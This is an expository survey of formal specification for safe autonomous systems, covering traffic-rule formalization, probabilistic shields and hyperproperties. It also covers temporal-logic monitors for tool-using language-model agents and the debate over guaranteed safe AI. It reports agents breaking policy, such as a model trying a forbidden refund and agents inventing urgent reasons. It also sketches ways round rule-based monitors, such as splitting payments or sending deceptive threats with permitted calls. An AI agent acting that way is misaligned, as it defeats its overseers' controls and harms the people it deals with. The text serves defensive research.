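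**Consistency.** A solver can check whether some run satisfies all the rules, but rules can easily pass this check for the wrong reason. Suppose one rule says the car must always travel at 1 m/s or more. This conflicts with stopping for a bus, but the solver will report that the rules are consistent because a run without any buses satisfies them all. To expose the conflict, the engineer has to add the laws of motion and require a run in which *duty* arises and no release ever comes. Because the car cannot halt, it must eventually pass the stopping point, so no run satisfies everything. Checking realizability is stricter than checking consistency.

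Greenman and colleagues point out that a formula can pass checks for particular mistakes and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic. Mutation comes closest to addressing this, because it has a person judge a concrete run instead of a formula.

### Learning a formula from labelled runs

People can also start from runs, labeling some acceptable and others unacceptable. A program then searches for a small formula that is true of the acceptable runs and false of the unacceptable ones. A few examples are rarely enough to identify the intended formula. Suppose a user accepts a run in which the car halts at the bus and waits, and rejects one in which it drives past. "The car eventually halts" fits both labels, but it would also allow the car to halt briefly and leave.

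Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, have the program choose which runs to ask about. It works as follows:

1. The user labels a few runs.
2. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels, and picks one of the smallest as its current guess.
3. It compares the guess with a rival from the list and finds a run on which they disagree.
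4. The user labels that run. The program discards every formula that gives the wrong answer, which always includes either the guess or the rival.
5. The program repeats this until it can no longer distinguish the guess from any remaining formula.

In one example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The user wants a delivery after every pickup, with no other pickup in between. At one point, the program's candidate formula requires a delivery after every pickup but allows other pickups in between. The program shows the user the run "pickup, pickup, deliver", and the user rejects it, which eliminates that formula. The program finds the right formula after 16 labels.

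The user never has to read a formula. For the bus rule, such a program could show a run in which the lights flash to the end and the car waits. A user who accepts this run would rule out strong until without knowing that there are two kinds of until.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 formulas, running the program five times on each, with a simulated user supplying the labels. The program found a formula equivalent to the target every time, even with as many as 5.1 million candidates to consider. It needed an average of 16.2 labels for the 20 formulas with no restriction on what could happen, and 12.5 for the 16 formulas in simulated environments, such as an office or a taxi service. These averages include ten random runs that the user labelled at the start, so the program requested only 6.2 and 2.5 further labels, respectively.

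The thorough comparison in step 5 is important. A quicker version stopped when the three leading rivals produced no question. With candidates ordered by size, this version succeeded in 92 of 100 unrestricted runs but only 40 of 80 runs in the environments.

Random testing did not reliably reveal these failures. Across several versions of the quick method, 135 runs in the environments ended with a wrong formula. Running 60 random tests on each formula exposed three of the 135, and running 300 exposed 21. The undetected wrong formulas disagreed with the intended ones on at most 0.2% of random runs. A formula can therefore behave as intended in almost all tests and still be wrong about a rare case.

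Users can also give hints in ordinary language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup". When the program used correct hints to narrow its search, it needed 10% to 16% fewer labels. When it narrowed its search using incorrect hints about the type of requirement, it succeeded in only 74 of 100 unrestricted runs and 43 of 80 runs in the environments. Even incorrect hints did not harm the thorough method when they only changed the order in which the program considered candidates.

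The simulated user never made a mistake, and Roy and Huang leave a study with real people to future work. One wrong label would permanently eliminate the intended formula. If a person mislabelled 5% of runs, the chance of getting all 16 labels right would be 44%.

The method also works only for small formulas so far. The user has to set a limit on formula size, and Roy and Huang assumed that this limit was known to within one symbol. Their largest target formulas had seven symbols, not counting brackets and "not". Remain has eight even if *duty*, *halted*, *released* and v = 0 each count as one. It has 11 when written without weak until, which the program does not use. In the one case tested, raising the limit from eight to nine symbols increased the number of candidates about sixfold, to 31.4 million, and the run took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

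Labels also cannot produce a rule that is missing from the list of candidates. If a user rejects a run in which the car speeds up to avoid its duty, no formula can separate that run from an acceptable one unless the program has an atom that describes speeding up.

### Traffic rules and recorded driving

Researchers can also check traffic rules by running the formulas on recordings of real drivers. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) formalized German rules for roads with separate carriageways. They wrote each rule as a condition and a duty, added the exceptions to the condition, and ran the formulas on recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China.

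Drivers followed the vehicle ahead too closely about 8% of the time in the German recording and about 4% of the time in the Chinese one. In both, roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind. About 1% of vehicles in the German recording and more than 2% in the Chinese one broke the "zipper" rule, under which vehicles from two lanes take turns where one lane ends.

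The lane-change result also illustrates vacuity. The rule applies only at the moment a car crosses the line, so violations were too rare to notice as a share of total driving time. They became visible only when the team measured them as a share of the time when the rule applied.

Esterle and colleagues write that a violation rate near 100% would probably indicate an error in the formula, and the recordings did help them correct their atoms. Lower rates are harder to interpret because they can depend on assumptions in the formula as well as on how people drive. The law requires enough distance to stop safely if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, but doesn't specify how to calculate it. The team allowed one second of reaction time, which adds about 28 metres to the required distance at 100 km/h. They think this is why they found many more violations than an earlier study did.

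Another number came from a court, which had ruled that a truck must be at least 10 km/h faster than the vehicle it overtakes. The team applied this figure to cars because they had no other. Drivers in the Chinese recording broke this rule much more often than those in the German one, but the drivers in the Chinese recording may have done nothing illegal, because the rule is German.

Other teams have formalized more of the law. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues drew on German regulations, an international convention and court decisions. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff covered junctions with and without signals. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* criticizes earlier formalizations, including those of Esterle and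 Maierhofer, for lacking evidence that they benefit real automated driving systems.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, formalized Chinese traffic rules and discussed their numerical thresholds in light of recorded driving. Consulting driving data is reasonable where the law is vague, as when it forbids drivers to "hinder" others without defining the word. But if engineers choose a threshold that most drivers meet, a low violation rate is no longer evidence that the formula is right.

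The pattern of violations can help show whether the formula or the driving is at fault. If violations cluster in one kind of situation, the formula may lack an exception. German law, for example, gives traffic on the main carriageway priority but also requires drivers to take turns where a lane ends, without making the second rule an exception to the first. A formula that covers only priority would count a driver who correctly lets another vehicle in as a violator. *Evaluation of The Recorded Trajectories in the Greater Munich Area* (2025), a summary of a master's thesis, found good compliance with speed and lane rules on one street but more variation on another with heavy traffic and tram tracks. An engineer would want to look at individual cases on the second street before blaming the drivers or the formula.

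Whether other drivers' violations count against a formula also depends on how the formula is used. They are no reason to weaken a requirement on the automated car, but a formula that other drivers often violate is a bad assumption about their behaviour, even if it reflects the law perfectly. Gressenbuch and Althoff therefore trained neural networks on motorway recordings to predict when drivers will break a rule (*Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*).

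Common behaviour would be a particularly poor test of a formula about school buses. In the Austin incident of January 2026, five other cars also passed the stopped bus. A recording of that street would show drivers violating the Stop formula at a very high rate, but the formula would still match the law.

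## Requirements that a rule about single runs cannot express

In the logics so far, a formula is evaluated on one run at a time, and a controller satisfies it if every run does. Some requirements do not have this form. A limit on the chance of a collision depends on how likely different runs are. Checking a ban on leaking private data requires comparing one run with another. Some harms are not captured by any atom, so no formula can refer to them.

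### Probability

Suppose a robotaxi's chance of a collision must stay below one in a million per hour of driving. This rule limits the distribution over runs, so no single run can break it. A car that meets the rule may still collide on a rare run, and a dangerous car may finish a run without a collision.

Engineers usually define that distribution by modeling the car and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of every next state after each action. Once a controller's way of choosing actions is fixed, the model gives a probability for any event, such as a collision within the hour.

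Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced in 1994, can state limits on such probabilities. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so the rule becomes:

P<0.000001 (F≤36000 collision)

The part in brackets is an ordinary temporal formula, "a collision within 36,000 steps", and the operator P limits the probability that a run satisfies it. P can also appear inside another formula. For example, P≥1 (G P<0.01 (F≤20 collision)) requires that, with probability 1, the car never enters a state where the risk of collision over the next two seconds is 1% or more. The hourly rule allows such states if the car enters them rarely enough.

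A probabilistic shield uses these numbers to decide which actions to permit. Suppose a car approaches a bend on a wet road:

| Situation | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bend | fast | 90% gets through, 10% skids |
| Before the bend | slow | 99% gets through, 1% skids |
| Skidding | brake | 95% recovers, 5% crashes |
| Skidding | steer | 80% recovers, 20% crashes |

An ordinary shield would forbid both speeds, since either can end in a crash. A probabilistic shield calculates the risk of each speed by working backwards from the crash. In a skid, braking gives the lowest risk of a crash, 5%. Going fast therefore carries a risk of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, and going slowly carries a risk of 0.05%. With a limit of 0.1%, the shield permits only "slow".

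In the example, both actions exceed the limit during a skid, so the shield needs a fallback, such as permitting only the least risky action. Small risks also add up over a trip, as they did for the perception shields. After 1,000 bends with a 0.05% crash risk at each, the chance of at least one crash is 39%.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues used formal verification to compute such risks from only the part of the model that matters for safety. Shielded learners needed far fewer training episodes in Pac-Man and in a task with service robots.

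If the model is finite and its probabilities are known, standard algorithms can find the lowest achievable chance of reaching a bad state. Synthesis is much harder when a formula nests one P operator inside another. Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues proved in 2006 that no procedure can decide in general whether there is a controller that satisfies a given PCTL formula.

In practice, the probabilities are rarely known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes shields for models that give only a range for each probability. These shields permit exactly those controllers that are safe for all probabilities in the ranges. The ranges can be estimated from samples. The safety guarantee then holds with high confidence, and more samples let the controller collect more reward.

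The shields in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) require information only about which next states are possible, not how likely they are. They can also enforce liveness, such as visiting a place repeatedly. The proof requires a known, finite model, so a crude grid had to be used instead for a simulated lunar lander with eight continuous variables. The shielded craft landed safely on its pad in 87% of 200 runs, but the proof does not cover this case.

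Proving that a failure is very unlikely requires a very accurate model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For this bound to keep the robotaxi's collision risk within one in a million over 36,000 steps, ε would have to be below about three in a hundred billion, even if the proof itself left no risk. Testing the car directly would take about three million hours without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rule holds.

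### Comparing one run with another

Suppose riders who request the same robotaxi trip must pay the same fare. Consider two possible runs of the pricing program:

| | Trip | Rider's phone | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | station to airport | new | $30 |
| Run 2 | station to airport | old | $24 |

Neither run is wrong by itself. A program that always charges $30 for this trip treats everyone equally, and so does one that always charges $24. A formula about single runs that accepts both programs has to allow both runs, so it also accepts a program that chooses between the two prices based on the age of the phone.

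A requirement that relates several runs to each other is a hyperproperty. HyperLTL, an extension of LTL, can express many of them by adding quantifiers over runs. The symbol ∀π means "for every run π", ∃π means "for some run π", and a subscript shows which run a value belongs to. The fare rule becomes:

∀π ∀π′. (fare_π = fare_π′) W (trip_π ≠ trip_π′)

For every pair of runs, the fares must be equal at each step until the trips differ. The two runs in the table violate this immediately, because the trips are the same and the fares are not. The formula depends on which cases count as alike. If fares rise with demand, two riders can request the same trip an hour apart and pay different amounts, so *trip* has to include the level of demand.

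A ban on leaks has the same form, with the emails a program sends in place of *fare* and everything it receives apart from a private file in place of *trip*. The formula then requires the emails to stay the same whatever the file contains. This is so strict that an assistant violates it by consulting a private calendar and telling a colleague "Tuesday is free". A language model that picks its words at random also violates it, even if it leaks nothing, because its emails vary from run to run. For such a model, the rule would have to compare distributions of emails.

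Whether a tool can synthesize a program from a HyperLTL formula depends mainly on the quantifiers. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesizing Reactive Systems from Hyperproperties*, established these results:

| Quantifiers | Synthesis |
|---|---|
| only "for some run" | decidable |
| "for some run", any number of times, then one "for every run" | decidable |
| the same, then two or more "for every run" | undecidable |
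| "for every run", then "for some run" | undecidable |
| only "for every run", two or more times | undecidable in general |
| the same, but with dependencies that can be put in order | decidable |

The last two rows matter most for fairness and secrecy. Suppose the fare may depend only on the trip, and a medical alert only on the rider's health data. The program then acts as two programs that must jointly satisfy a specification without sharing their information. No algorithm can solve this problem in general. It becomes decidable if the outputs' sets of permitted inputs can be ordered so that each set contains the one before. The fare rule alone meets this condition, because the fare may depend only on the trip and every other output may depend on all inputs.

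For the undecidable cases, a tool can search for programs up to a given size. According to *Program Repair for Hyperproperties* (2021), this has worked on small examples, such as a puzzle in which three cryptographers at dinner want to find out whether one of them paid the bill, without learning which one. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner showed in *Controller Synthesis for Hyperproperties* (2021) that the problem is also decidable for all of HyperLTL if the tool only has to control a given system with finitely many states.

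A shield has the further problem that it works on one run, while the rule also concerns runs that never took place. For the fare rule, the simplest solution is to withhold the rider's phone and account data from the pricing program. For the private file, an engineer can use a stricter rule about single runs that forbids sending any email after reading the file. This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless emails.

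### Temporal rules for agents that use software tools

That stricter rule is typical of those that researchers now write for language-model agents. Such an agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as *book_flight* with a destination and a class. Tool calls suit temporal logic well because software records each one exactly, so many atoms need no camera or classifier. Two common rules are:

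Approval: ¬pay W approved

Secrecy: G(readPrivate → G ¬sendOutside)

Under the approval rule, one approval permits every later payment. To close this loophole, the rule must apply to each payment p separately: ¬pay(p) W approved(p), where p includes the recipient and the amount.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a simple language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, the program checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. In tests, these rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions and all the hazardous actions of simulated household robots. Rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for the robots caught only 71% of the hazards, though 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous.

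Other rules depend on earlier calls and on stored records. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop's customer service agent that may open an order only after successfully looking up the user, and only if the order belongs to that user. The paper's system, Agent-C, uses a solver to check each call as the language model writes it and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule.

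In one test, a user who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions but still tried to issue the refund, and Agent-C prevented it.

Across models with downloadable weights, agents followed the rules in 38% of cases without protection, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C scores 100% by design, because it blocks every call that breaks a written rule. This score does not show that the rules cover everything, and an agent that did nothing would also get 100%. The share of tasks that agents completed within the rules is more informative. With Agent-C, that share rose from 72% to 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66% to 71% for GPT-5.

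Blocking a call does not tell an agent what to do instead, and some agents repeat the blocked call until time runs out. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, address this by treating the rules as a game between the agent and its environment, as in reactive synthesis. Their system marks which calls are unsafe at each point and which make progress towards the goal. One example is a company's travel policy, with x and y standing for the two cities:

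- Check the distance before booking: ¬booked(x, y) W checkedDistance(x, y)
- Take no flight under 500 km: G(short(x, y) → G ¬bookedFlight(x, y))
- Complete the booking: F bookingConfirmed(x, y)

If the agent tries to book before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the policy and suggests checking the distance. A solver checks limits on a call's details, such as who may fly business class.

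The main score was the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts. For GPT-5.4 mini, MENTOR raised this score from 62% to 77% on one set of tasks and from 21% to 40% on a set about retail. The scores are far below 100% partly because the agent must also finish the job. The system also relies on a language model to translate the manual into formulas, with no guarantee that the translation is right. Another language model turns free text into atoms, for example by deciding whether a traveller has given an urgent reason, which agents without a shield often invented.

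### A harmful run in which every call is permitted

Some harms leave the record of tool calls unchanged. Suppose a landlord's agent must look up a tenant's record before writing to them and may write only to the address on file. Here are two possible runs:

| Step | Call | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up tenant | rent is five days late | rent is five days late |
| 2 | send email | "Your rent is late. Please pay or call us." | "Pay today or you will be evicted tomorrow." |

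The threat in run B is false and could frighten a tenant into borrowing at a ruinous rate. But both runs consist of the same calls to the same address in the same order, so every atom has the same value in both. Any formula built from these atoms that forbids run B also forbids the ordinary reminder. PCTL and HyperLTL don't help, because they use the same atoms.

An engineer could add an atom that detects the word "evicted" and require an eviction notice on file, but the agent could then threaten to tell the tenant's employer instead. A broader atom, "the email is misleading", would need a language model to judge it, and the model's mistakes would undermine the rule just as a misread bus signal does. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that MENTOR cannot ensure that what an agent writes is correct, because it checks only tool calls. They consider it unsuitable for tasks that involve talking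 to people.

A rule about single runs can still catch some harms that are spread over several permitted calls. For example, an agent that may pay up to $1,000 without approval could split a $9,000 payment into ten. A rule about the running total would catch this, although storing numbers can make synthesis undecidable. A similar rule would not work for deception, which so far cannot be measured.

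### Is specification the bottleneck for provable safety?

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that advanced AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees of safety. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model. Their paper supplies most of an argument that specification is the bottleneck:

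1. Powerful AI systems need guarantees at least as strong as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, and testing alone cannot provide them. ChatGPT underwent months of evaluation, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.
2. A proof covers only what the specification says, and only as far as the world model is accurate.
3. AI can take over much of the work of finding proofs, and a small, trusted program can check them.
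4. Writing the specification gets harder as a system's tasks become more open-ended. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. An easily measured substitute for harm may stop tracking it once a capable system optimizes for the substitute.

If all four are true, faster proofs make little difference where nobody can write down what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful, because they expect AI to help with specifications too, by suggesting them, criticizing them and finding cases where two candidates differ. They also note that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, "the car never hits a pedestrian" is simpler to formalize than "the camera software recognizes every pedestrian". But for the landlord's agent, the effect on the tenant is no easier to define than the wording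 of the email.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model and a specification only shift the problem to showing that the model matches a partly unknown world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have researchers study specific threats directly.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed-safety paper, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and this one makes them explicit so that others can check them. A model can be accurate without being exact, for example by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees.

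Ammann argues that engineers don't have to formalize everything people value. They can list states that a system must not enter, or prove only that a simpler backup controller could still return it to safety. This works well for a power grid, where engineers know which states are dangerous, but less well where harm cannot be undone, since a backup controller cannot unsend an email. Ammann partly accepts this, calling guaranteed safety a poor fit for chatbots because natural language is too open to specify.

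In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds says that supporters shift their position. They limit the method to well-understood domains when discussing its feasibility, but appeal to the dangers of advanced AI in general when arguing that it matters. Hatfield-Dodds also calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration.

The dispute over DNA synthesis machines shows what a workable specification can look like. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans is far beyond current biology. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, answers that nobody has to prove this. A biosafety board could list the permitted sequences, and engineers would then prove that the machine makes nothing else. The specification can use "on the list" as an atom because software can check it, unlike "harmless". However, the proof would not show that the board was right, and the machine could not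 make a useful new sequence until the board approved it.

Safeguarded AI, the main public programme based on these ideas, had changed its plans by 2026. The programme, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", programs that let an output through only if it comes with a valid proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme dropped its plan to train specialized AI systems because general-purpose models were improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities would soon exist anyway.

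Under the programme's thesis of May 2026, the £18 million set aside for that training goes instead to tools for modelling and proof. The thesis also describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to examine these carefully. Part of the programme develops ways to help them, such as showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

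Its first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. A firewall avoids the hardest specification problems because its rules concern data that software can read exactly. A successful firewall would meet the demand for a demonstration, but it would not show how to specify harm in an email.
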